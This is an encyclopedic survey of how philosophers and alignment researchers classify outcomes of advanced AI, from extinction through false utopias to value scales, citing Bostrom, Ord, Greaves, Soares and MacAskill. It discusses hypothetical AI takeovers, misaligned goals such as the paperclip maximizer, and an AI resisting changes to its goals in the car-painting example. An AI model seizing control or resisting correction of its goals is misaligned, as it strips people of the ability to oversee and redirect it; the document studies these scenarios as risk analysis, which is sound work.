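# How outcomes of advanced AI are classified, from extinction to near misses and failed utopias

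## What is being classified, and the terms it needs

Since the early 2000s, philosophers and AI researchers have tried to classify the futures that very capable artificial intelligence could bring about. In some, there are no people left. In others, people live comfortably but have no say in anything. In a few, things go about as well as they could. The classifications cover the long-run condition the world settles into after the technology arrives. Effects on jobs or elections over the next decade matter here only if they change that condition.

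Most of these writers have a superintelligence in mind. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. A corporation doesn't qualify either, because Bostrom thought it too loosely integrated to count as an intellect. He argued that a superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to bring about almost any outcome it aimed at, so its goals matter a great deal.

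### The simplest division

The simplest classification sorts advanced AI into three classes by its goals and adds a fourth class for worlds that never get such an AI.

A friendly AI pursues goals whose achievement humans would value. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose top goal is philanthropy. It could end disease and ageing and give everybody a share in the benefits.

A near-friendly AI pursues something close to what humans value but gets the rest wrong. The draft essay *The AI design space near the FAI* gives the example of an AI that cuts people's brains apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of each hemisphere.

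An unfriendly AI has goals whose pursuit leaves nothing that humans would value. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) discussed an AI that tries to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and exterminates humanity in the process of turning the solar system into computing hardware.

In the remaining class nobody builds a superintelligence, either because nobody can or because people decide against it. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors classify the ways humanity might survive AI, and in one such "survival story" scientific barriers stop AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful.

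Not everyone gives near-friendly AI a class of its own. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes only three kinds of genie: one that a person can safely ask to do whatever they ought to wish for, one for which no wish is safe, and one without much power or intelligence. An almost-right genie belongs with the unsafe ones. To show why, Yudkowsky imagined a device that makes any outcome its owner specifies come true. The owner's mother is in a burning building, and he tells the device to get her as far from the building's centre as possible. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. He rules out explosions, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each outcome he rules out leaves other disasters possible, because what he wants for his mother depends on nearly everything he values. Yudkowsky concluded that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human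 morality. In a May 2024 note, he added that the essay is about how much an AI would have to *want*, and that he never meant it to show that an AI could not *understand* human values.

The draft on near-friendly AI raises a different concern, that the worst AIs are those close to being friendly. Three classes are enough to judge whether a future is acceptable, but they put quick extinction in the same class as a cosmos full of torment.

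### From "friendly AI" to alignment

The term "friendly AI" comes from Yudkowsky's early writings. In April 2001 he emailed an announcement of the first version of a text on the subject, which he had begun the previous September as part of a longer paper. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, came out on 3 May, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* followed on 15 June.

Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, taken by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term sets a standard of behaviour without prescribing a particular design. He did not claim to have a full account of which behaviour meets that standard, and wrote that asking twenty futurists would produce twenty answers. His quick summary included an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity. He considered an AI that kills a human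 unfriendly in most scenarios, but he allowed for extenuating circumstances and drew a comparison with a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it.

"Unfriendly" can mislead because it suggests malice, which the AI that works on the Riemann hypothesis does not have. *What is Friendly AI?* applies the word to the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, but then argues that Hollywood's portrayal is wrong, because human-like hostility is a product of evolution and will not appear in source code on its own.

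Most researchers now use the term "alignment", which suggests pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers point a rocket. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, described the research problem as how to build advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes, and listed "Friendly AI" among its older names. He credited the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the narrower phrase "value alignment problem", for the task of matching an AI's preferences to human preferences, perhaps idealised ones.

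In discussions of outcomes, alignment means the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers, or humanity, would want it to pursue. Makers and humanity may want different things, and Bostrom counted it as a failure if the creators of a superintelligence build it to serve only themselves. Such an AI could match its makers' wishes exactly and still be unfriendly to everyone else, so knowing that somebody has "solved alignment" is not enough to tell which future follows.

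### Value functions, paperclips and the reach of an AI

Much of this literature describes goals with a value function, also called a utility function. It gives every possible history of the world a number, with higher numbers for better histories. An agent with the utility function U rates each action *a* open to it by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × U(*h*)

The sum runs over the possible histories *h*, and P(*h* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to history *h* if it takes action *a*. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

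The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes an AI whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts a thousand years therefore counts as much as a thousand that last one year each. Nothing else affects the AI's utility. Because matter and energy are useful for making paperclips, the AI tries to get control of them, including the matter in human bodies.

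The paperclips are a stand-in. *Squiggle Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build a machine to maximise them and because they carry little emotional weight. Arbital defines "paperclip" as any configuration of matter that humans would find worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective, one tolerant of strange minds and unfamiliar ways of living. A galaxy of odd but happy aliens therefore doesn't count as paperclips, but a noble-sounding goal can still lead to them. An AI whose only goal is to eliminate cancer could vaporise every human, and one whose goal is to maximise smiles could cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

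The wiki entry *random utility function* gives an argument for grouping so many different goals together. Let V be the value function by which humans would grade the future, and suppose a superintelligence brings about the best attainable world according to a randomly drawn utility function U. The entry claims that, with very high probability, this world scores close to zero on V. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky concluded that a universe without human values would be "moral noise", with nothing wonderful about its strangeness.

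The argument has weak points. Developers do not draw goals at random, and the claim alone gives no estimate of how far a trained system's goals would be from human values. The *Squiggle Maximizer* entry concedes in a footnote that some version of moral realism might hold in practice, in which case intelligent minds might come to share certain values that nobody gave them. Humanity also may not have a single V. Bostrom thought that even one person might have no top goal.

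Bostrom's paperclip maker converts the Earth first and then growing portions of space. It could expand no further than the reachable universe, which is everything that a ship or signal leaving Earth could ever get to. Many writers call this region our future light cone. It is finite because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of range, but it still holds an enormous number of galaxies. For anyone who adds up value wherever it occurs, nearly everything at stake lies beyond Earth.

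How long an outcome lasts matters as much as how far it extends. Lock-in means that values or institutions are fixed so firmly that later generations cannot change them. The essay *what is lock in* collects definitions of the term. A loose one covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. A stricter one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, requires an AI that is the world's single highest decision-maker and whose values do not change.

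Bostrom gave a reason to expect such values to persist. An agent judges its options by its current goals, so if its top goal is X and it foresees that coming to want Y would make X less likely, it will not make the change. *What is Friendly AI?* applies the point to a car factory. An AI whose absolute goal is to paint cars green will resist when the factory switches to red, because it would paint fewer cars green if it adopted the new goal. The article adds that designers can avoid this by building the AI from the start to treat its goals as possibly mistaken. Stability can also be desirable, since the same reasoning implies that Bostrom's friendly superintelligence would stay friendly.

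### Four questions

Classifications differ because their authors start from different questions. Four come up again and again:

- What happens to people?
- Who or what steers events?
- How good is the future as a whole, counting everything in it that matters?
- How did the AI come to have its goals?

The forum post *Ranking the endgames of AI development* distinguishes several of these. It arranges end states in a tree whose branches depend on whether an AI takes over and whether anyone solved alignment. Further branches depend on whether more than half of the humans in the resulting world would rather be alive than dead, whether they live better on average than people did in 2025, and whether society values the welfare of animals and possibly sentient AIs.

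An invented future shows how much the answers can differ. A company trains an AI to keep its customers content, but a flaw in the training leaves it with the sole goal of keeping every human on Earth comfortable. The AI takes control of the world's governments without hurting anybody. Ten thousand years later, ten billion people lead long, healthy, pleasant lives, but they cannot change anything important by vote or protest. The AI lets no ship leave the solar system because it could not look after people so far away.

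People in this future live well but have no control over its course. Its overall value is much harder to judge. Ten billion good lives are worth a great deal compared with an empty universe, the usual zero point on scales of this kind. But they are almost nothing compared with what the other galaxies could have held, so a person who cares most about lost potential may rate this world nearly as bad as extinction. Someone who puts survival first would call it a success, and someone concerned mainly with suffering might even be relieved that no misery spreads to the stars.

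The AI got its goals by accident. If the company's owners had chosen the same goals on purpose, the world would be identical, though the cause would be different. Or suppose the AI runs trillions of simulated minds in pain as part of its planning. The people on Earth would notice no difference, but the future as a whole would be far worse.

### End states and causes

The fate of people, the control of events and the worth of the whole future describe an end state, while the origin of the AI's goals describes part of the route to it. Much writing on AI safety classifies routes. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the circumstances that could produce a dangerous AI, arguing that anyone who has to handle such a system needs to know how it became dangerous. He thought the film plot in which robots become self-aware and rebel was probably the least likely path.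 Shorter lists of hazards often distinguish accident, misuse and structural pressure, such as competition that pushes every developer to take risks that none of them wants.

Causes and end states do not correspond one to one. Bostrom described two end states that could result from a single cause, a well-meaning team's mistake in designing the goal system. One is the universe of paperclips. The other is a "false utopia", which people today might judge desirable but which has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

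Different causes can also produce the same end state, as in the paperclip story. According to the Alignment Forum entry, many readers took the story to be about people who give an AI the wrong goal, a failure of "outer alignment". Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of "inner alignment", in which the AI's internal processes settle on an arbitrary goal instead of the one people gave it. The two failures need different remedies, but the universe fills up with paperclips in both cases. A list of hazards can therefore help a developer decide what to guard against, but it is little help in deciding which outcome would be worst.

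That decision matters because effort is limited and some outcomes trade off against others. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* discusses whether to focus on ensuring that humanity survives or on improving its future if it does. The usual case for survival is that extinction is permanent, whereas most other effects of present actions fade over time. The essay argues that institutions enforced by advanced AI could also last extremely long, and it considers their creation fairly likely within our lifetimes.

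People also have to decide which outcomes to avoid first. An essay on Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering warns that more alignment research could, up to a point, raise the risk of a near miss, in which an AI is so close to aligned that it fills the world with suffering minds, whereas an AI that only made paperclips would have filled it with metal. Tomasik was unsure which kind of AI would cause more suffering in total. But someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering still has reason to ask what kind of alignment research to support, a question that hardly arises for someone who only wants to prevent extinction.

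In his paper, Bostrom also considered how soon superintelligence should be built. He argued that if it is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, and that it could then help remove other dangers, such as war with advanced nanotechnology. Humanity may therefore have to survive only one of these risks if superintelligence comes first, rather than both in turn if nanotechnology does. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. But he compared the number of risks without accounting for their likelihood or severity. If a few more decades of preparation lowered the chance of a botched superintelligence by more than they raised the chance of a ruinous war, waiting would be safer. How long to wait also depends on which outcomes count as botched. Someone who thinks a false utopia is nearly as bad as extinction should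 accept a longer delay than someone who finds one tolerable.

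## Existential catastrophe and its varieties

Writers on AI risk often use the term "existential catastrophe" for the futures they most want to prevent. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) develops the idea by sorting dangers according to how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft harms one person, who recovers, while a genocide destroys a people but leaves the rest of humanity alive. An existential disaster affects everyone and allows no recovery, because intelligent life from Earth either dies out or permanently loses most of what it could have become. The second outcome is harder to classify because it includes futures in which somebody survives.

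### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by a T. S. Eliot poem. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, humanity survives but never becomes "posthuman", his word for a society whose members have far greater abilities and far longer lives than ours. In a shriek, a posthuman world arises but contains only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

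Bostrom puts his two entries about an AI with faulty goals in different classes. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is a bang, and his example is much like Yudkowsky's AI that destroys humanity to solve a mathematical problem. Bostrom ranked it the fourth most likely bang, behind malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we may be living in. "Flawed superintelligence" is a shriek. A badly programmed AI again takes over and pursues the wrong goals, but some kind of posthuman world results.

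The pair comes close to a distinction that is important in later work, between a wide miss, in which an AI's goals have nothing to do with human values, and a near miss, in which they almost match. An AI that cares only about a calculation is a wide miss, while one that builds a narrow version of a desirable world has probably learned some of what people want. But Bostrom separated the two entries by the world that results, not by how far each AI's goals were from human values, and the two classifications don't always match. For example, an AI that shares nearly every human value but puts too much weight on preventing pain might kill everyone painlessly, which would be a bang caused by a near miss.

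A shriek can also be worse than an empty universe. One of the paper's examples is an upload, a human mind copied from a brain into a computer, which makes itself superintelligent and then arranges the world to suit itself. Bostrom wrote that in the worst case the result would be "worse than worthless".

AI fits less easily among the crunches. In a footnote to that class, he considered a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and doubted that it belonged there. The AI would have to be so limited that it did not count as a form of posthumanity itself; otherwise the outcome is a shriek. (He wrote "whimper" in the note, but its place in the paper suggests that he meant "crunch".)

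A whimper can happen without a programming error. Machine minds can copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve quickly. Those that spend some of their resources on play or art grow more slowly than those that spend everything on growth, and eventually the second kind may own nearly everything. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require a single authority at the top, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

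### Technological maturity

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the scheme and replaced posthumanity with technological maturity as the dividing line. A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It could then send self-replicating probes to the stars, redesign human biology and build artificial minds, though it need not do any of these things as long as it could do them quickly if it chose.

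In the revised scheme, human extinction means that humanity dies out before it reaches maturity. For example, an AI might release a virus that kills everyone, and its own computers might stop a month later because nobody is left to run the power stations.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never matures. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, reach a plateau, or collapse and recover repeatedly. A world government that used AI surveillance to block all further technology would produce a plateau. Bostrom thought endless cycles of collapse would be hard to sustain, because each cycle is another chance for humanity either to progress to maturity or to collapse irreversibly.

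In flawed realization, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably ...". "Dismally" means that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put things right. In the subclass of unconsummated realization, humanity never puts its technology to good use. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines replace biological minds but have no conscious experience, so there is great wealth but nobody to enjoy it. In ephemeral realization, things go well at first but the arrangement is bound to decay. Destructive competition among machine intelligences, which Bostrom classed as a "whimper" in 2002, now belongs here.

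In the remaining class, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects but later loses them. For example, a friendly superintelligence might govern well for a million years and then be defeated by a stronger alien machine. Bostrom saw no practical reason to worry about this, since all anyone can do about it now is help humanity reach maturity in good condition. A mature civilisation would also be less vulnerable, because it would have many settlements, few dangerous technologies left to discover and superintelligent advice.

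The paperclip maximizer is hard to classify because Bostrom defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A paperclip maximizer that has killed every human could meet that description. Read literally, the scheme counts its universe as a flawed realization, in which "humanity" survives and matures. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves avoided this result in many cases by defining extinction as the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. Under her definition, the survival of an AI without feelings would not by itself count as the survival of humanity.

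### Ord's three kinds, and three kinds of dystopia

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorted existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with civilisation intact but in a terrible form, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). His scheme does not consider technological maturity. The table applies all three schemes to the outcomes above and to one in which the survivors of a war never rebuild.

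| Invented AI outcome | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's virus kills everyone and the machines soon fail | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| AI-run armies wreck industry and survivors never rebuild it | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| A harsh government uses AI surveillance to freeze technology | Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable dystopia |
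| Machines without consciousness replace people | Shriek, or whimper if gradual | Flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| A friendly superintelligence and everyone in its care fall to an alien one | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Extinction |

Ord further divided dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives examples of each kind.

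An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The writer Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the rules, but they last because the others would kill the first person to defy them.

An enforced dystopia is one that suits some of its inhabitants, who impose it on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the usual fictional example, and the EA Forum entry suggests North Korea as a real one limited to a single country.

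A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want. An example is a world of machines without consciousness. The machines may insist that they are conscious and that their lives are worth living, but on many theories no one in that world has a life that can go well or badly. This is the hardest kind of dystopia to recognise from inside, because the usual evidence of a bad society, people who want to leave or change it, would be missing.

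### How much loss is enough?

All three schemes treat the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as the outcome to prevent, but "most" has no agreed meaning. Ord chose not to define potential precisely, but he offered one simple approach in a passage that appears in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It equates humanity's potential with the best future still open to it. Under this approach, a catastrophe happens when the best remaining future is worth only a small fraction of the best one previously within reach.

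On this approach, an AI takeover that left people a one-in-a-million chance of regaining control would not be a catastrophe, because the best future would still be open. Greaves examined definitions based on expected value instead, which weight each possible future by its probability. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

L(C) > α × L(X)

Here L(C) is the amount by which C lowers the expected value of the future, L(X) is the amount by which immediate, painless extinction would lower it, and the fraction α sets the cut-off. She suggested that 90% would be a natural choice for α and that 50% would also be reasonable. Because the concept is vague, she thought it right for the definition to be vague too.

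Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, on a scale where painless extinction scores 0. A takeover that lowers this value to 30 reduces it by 70%, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if the cut-off α is 50% but not if it is 90%. A takeover that leads to lasting torment, with a value of −50, reduces it by 150% and counts at either cut-off.

The formula fails if the future was already expected to be worse than extinction. If its expected value is −10, L(X) is −10 and the 90% threshold is −9, so even an event that changes nothing would qualify as a catastrophe. Greaves accepted that her definitions pick out very bad events only if early extinction is enormously bad, and that people who doubt this need another benchmark. Some writers object to any single cut-off and prefer to grade futures by degree.

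### Who judges potential?

People can identify human extinction or stagnation without making a value judgement, but Bostrom acknowledged that flawed realization and subsequent ruination depend on what makes a future good. He considered some cases uncontroversial, such as a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. Others depend on disputed questions about population size, average welfare and changes to human nature.

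Bostrom's two papers show that how bad a delay seems depends on what is valued. In 2002 he noted that if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a shriek, unless medicine or frozen storage had kept those people from dying. He left open whether a desirable future must include them. In 2013 he added up value over the lifetime of the universe and called a delay of several million years "brief".

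The comfortable caretaker world from the previous section, where an AI keeps ten billion people content and confined to the solar system, is another test. If it lasts a billion years, it will contain 10^19 years of human life. Bostrom's lower estimate for the accessible universe is 10^34 years of biological human life, so if value is measured by total years lived, the caretaker world loses all but one part in a thousand trillion of what was possible. Someone who cares about how well people live, and not how many there are, might think very little has gone wrong. In a similar example from the EA Forum entry, everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, yet a classical utilitarian could call that world a dystopia.

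Asking people what future they want does not settle which future would be good. Bostrom imagined a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they could choose a future that looked best at the time but was dismally flawed. He recommended keeping options open so that later people with better judgement can decide. On this view, control of the future is valuable even to someone who has not decided what the future should contain.

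AI raises the question of whose potential counts. Ord intended "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we create. On his definition, AIs that take over and then flourish could therefore fulfill humanity's potential, even if no humans had any say in what happened. The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* depends on the premise that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, which the report concedes is open to question.

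One way around the difficulty is to classify outcomes by what happens to people and rate them later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates biological extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and gives each its own probability. It defines disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence and of any means of restoring it. The caretaker world clearly fits this definition, however pleasant it is. Separate probabilities also keep an argument that AI could cause serious harm from being mistaken for an argument that it could cause extinction. But they are not enough to decide which of the three outcomes to prevent first.

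### What counts as permanent?

Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as an "endurable" risk because humanity could eventually recover, though he stressed that this did not make it acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so demoted disasters that cause mass suffering without extinction. This criticism of his definition is only partly fair, since an everlasting Reich could qualify as an existential catastrophe without extinction. But he did exclude suffering that ends, however vast, and a reader may reasonably want a ranking of disasters that includes it.

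Permanence is also hard to observe. Greaves described a hypothetical dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful AI. A resistance forms and expects to win within a lifetime. Only the inner circle knows that the AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow. Everyone else might rationally go on hoping until the end of history. A definition that required a catastrophe to be reflected in people's beliefs would therefore not count this one.

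If people living under a permanent regime discover that it is permanent, their estimate of the future's value collapses that day, and a careless definition would count the discovery as a catastrophe. Greaves preferred to ask what difference an event would cause. By that test the takeover is the catastrophe, because it causes the loss that the discovery only reveals. She also considered using objective chances, like a fair coin's even chance of heads, so that the regime's permanence would not depend on anybody's evidence, but it is unclear which science should supply those chances.

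People living after an AI takeover could therefore rarely be certain that an existential catastrophe had occurred. But a high chance that a takeover would be permanent is reason enough to try to prevent it.

### One label for emptiness and torment

The term "existential catastrophe" can cover both an empty universe and one full of people in agony. People who give great weight to suffering will object that the second is incomparably worse, and that using the same term for both obscures the difference.

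As Bostrom defined it, an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. The term is meant to identify a kind of loss, and people can still rank the outcomes it covers. Bostrom also noted that some states may be much worse than death and that he could add a level of "hellish severity" to his chart of risks, but he did not pursue the idea. The risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is now called s-risk.

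The reply works for Bostrom's definition but less well for maxipok, the rule he attached to it. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. For example, one AI project might have a 60% chance of an OK outcome and a 40% chance of painless extinction, while another has a 61% chance of an OK outcome and a 39% chance of endless torment. Someone following maxipok would choose the second. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and it seems that one should not follow it here.

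### Why would extinction be bad?

If an AI killed everyone, more than eight billion people would die, many of them perhaps in terror. Some philosophers think this would be bad only because of the deaths and suffering. Others think it would be bad mostly because all the people who could have lived afterwards would never exist.

Derek Parfit made the best-known case for the second view, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He believed most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

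Bostrom calculated that if one billion people lived on Earth at any time for a billion years, with lifespans of about a hundred years, there would be 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. This calculation assumes that a good life adds the same value whether or not the person already exists. People who think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody may reject this assumption, since those who never come to exist suffer no loss. The philosopher James Lenman has argued that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, provided it is not too soon.

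Still, the deaths alone do not seem to explain why people single extinction out. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, pointed out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and early. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Some think this matters because of the number of good lives still to come, others because it conserves something precious that already exists.

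Two hypothetical cases show the difference between objecting to the deaths in an extinction and objecting to the loss of future lives. In the first, AI companions are so satisfying that people freely stop having children, and the last human dies contentedly of old age. Someone who objects only to the deaths would find little wrong with this, but someone who counts lost lives would consider it nearly as bad as a massacre. In the second, an AI kills everyone in their sleep and then fills the galaxy with happy digital minds. Someone who objects to the deaths would see eight billion murders, while someone who counts lives may find that little value was lost overall.

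A few philosophers doubt that human extinction would be a loss. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people, and Todd May takes seriously the idea that our disappearance would be good because of what we do to animals. Someone could hold either view and still condemn an AI that killed people to bring about extinction.

People who want humanity to continue may disagree about whether digital descendants would count as humanity. As Mogensen explained, someone who wants to conserve what exists will look for minds and bodies like ours, and may regard radically alien successors as the end of humanity. Someone more concerned with the values that govern the future could accept very strange successors, as long as they became strange for the right reasons.

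## Scales that grade how good the future is

A single cut-off between catastrophe and success groups very different futures together. If catastrophe means losing at least half of humanity's potential, a world that achieves 55% of it counts as a success, and so does one that achieves nearly all of it. Some writers therefore grade futures on a scale that has more than two levels and usually includes a zero.

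### Seven bins

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the alignment non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted outcomes into seven bins. Many of the divisions were Bensinger's, and Soares assigned a probability to each bin. They graded what happens to the part of the universe humanity could settle, which Soares pictured as a sphere of stars about 250 million light-years in radius, with aliens somewhere beyond it.

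| Bin | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than 95%, but as good as filling the universe with lives more than 100 times as good as today's human lives |
| Pretty Good | As good as filling the universe with lives 1 to 100 times as good as today's |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
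| Unconscious Meh | In the same range, but with almost no conscious experience, like a universe of paperclips |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not the worst possible |
| Strong Dystopia | What an agent would produce if it set out to make the future as bad as possible by human standards |

The multiples of 1 and 100 come from a numerical version of the scale, in which people can enter their own probabilities. They are benchmarks of value, so a future need not consist of lives like ours to count as Pretty Good, as long as it is equally valuable.

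The standards are high. In the comfortable caretaker world, an AI keeps ten billion people content but never lets them leave the solar system. Anyone who adds up value across the whole universe would have to classify this world as Conscious Meh because nearly every galaxy is empty, though most of its inhabitants would probably disagree.

### The empty universe as zero

An empty universe is a natural zero because nothing in it is good or bad for anyone. Unlike a plain ranking from best to worst, a scale with a zero can show that a future is worse than nothing, or that one future is twice as good as another.

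Human extinction need not leave the universe empty, though. Animals might survive on Earth, and aliens might later settle the galaxies humans never reached. Soares guessed that a randomly chosen alien civilisation would make a much better universe than an empty one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) avoids part of this problem by grading the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Suppose humanity fills some galaxies with a civilisation worth 15, and aliens would otherwise have filled them with one worth 20. Humanity's future then scores 15 when compared with an empty universe, but −5 when graded by the difference it makes.

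The two Meh bins cover the same range of value and differ only in whether anyone is conscious. A universe of paperclips with no minds has nobody for whom things could go well or badly, so most people can agree that its value is close to zero. A universe full of conscious but mediocre lives is harder to grade because its value depends on how those lives feel and on how much pleasure it takes to make up for pain.

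Control over the future does not, in principle, require consciousness. Soares illustrated this with a thought experiment about a time machine that performs random actions, checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips, and, if it hasn't, resets history and tries again. The machine steers the universe to a very specific state without any thought or feeling. The thought experiment is weaker evidence about real AI systems, which cannot reset history and have to plan instead, because planning might turn out to involve something like experience.

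Soares was unsure that consciousness is the right dividing line. He found it plausible that, on reflection, people would strongly prefer a universe of alien creatures with a rich history and culture to an empty one, even if none of the creatures felt anything. Such a civilisation could rank above both Meh bins.

### Soares's odds

Soares estimated how likely each bin would be if a given scenario came about. His figures do not account for how likely the scenario itself is.

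He gave utopia a 100% chance, after rounding, if humanity succeeds in aiming superintelligence at what humanity would ideally want. The figure is so high largely because his definition assumes that people have solved every problem involved in aiming the AI. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* objects that the figure may hold for such strong definitions of alignment, but that under weaker ones society would also need the will and the capacity to pursue ideal values. For example, engineers might say they had aligned a superintelligence that faithfully obeys a small group of owners, but the 100% would not apply to that case.

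Soares also considered aliens who take over everything with the help of a superintelligence that shares their values. He expected most of these futures to be "pretty good" or "meh" by human standards, with few dystopias, partly because he doubted that most advanced aliens are conscious. He put the chance that many, rather than few, advanced species are conscious at 25% or 33%, assuming his picture of consciousness contained no huge mistakes. He gave about a one in four chance that it did contain them. He thought both the best and the worst alien futures would probably come from conscious species.

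For misaligned AI, he put the odds of Conscious Meh to Unconscious Meh at 1 to 9, or 10% and 90%. He gave Dystopia "almost nothing", which in his notation means more than zero but less than half a percent. He thought aliens would share more values with us than a misaligned AI would, because evolution shaped both them and us, while AI training is a very different process. He therefore expected the AI's universe to be simpler and more uniform. People who think that training on human writing gives AI systems many human-like values would give lower odds to Unconscious Meh, but not necessarily higher odds to the good outcomes.

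Soares warned that these numbers were "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff" and did not come from a quantitative model. Converting his odds to percentages makes them easier to read but no more reliable. They still show that he disagreed with people who expect a failure of alignment to produce a hell, since he expected a future much closer in value to nothing.

### Common-sense utopia and eutopia

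The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argued that a future at the top of Soares's scale is probably very hard to reach, even if humanity survives with its freedom intact. Their essay is part of *Better Futures*, MacAskill's series on improving the long-run future.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia, or near-best future, achieves at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly-great future achieves at least 50%. The essay uses "eutopia" because the Greek root means "good", whereas "utopia" suggests perfection or a place that cannot exist.

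The percentages need a unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value by comparing gambles, with near-term extinction as the zero. Let E be a eutopia and F some other future. E is more than twice as good as F if a 50–50 gamble between E and extinction would be better than F for certain. More generally, if F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of E and probability 1 − *p* of extinction, then

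V(F) = *p* × V(E)

If extinction has zero value, a future that achieves 30% of eutopia's value is as good as a 30% chance of eutopia and a 70% chance of extinction. This is the standard way to measure preferences in decision theory, applied here to what is better overall. It assumes, among other things, that any two futures can be compared, and some reasonable moral views reject these assumptions.

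MacAskill and Moorhouse's main test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Science advances, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. Many people would say this is about as good as a future could be. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the view behind that judgement "easygoing liberalism".

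They think the view is probably wrong, but they admit that the alternative is not intuitively obvious. If common-sense utopia achieves less than 60% of eutopia's value, people should hope for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction over guaranteed common-sense utopia. This claim is only about what to hope for, since someone might think the gamble better and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

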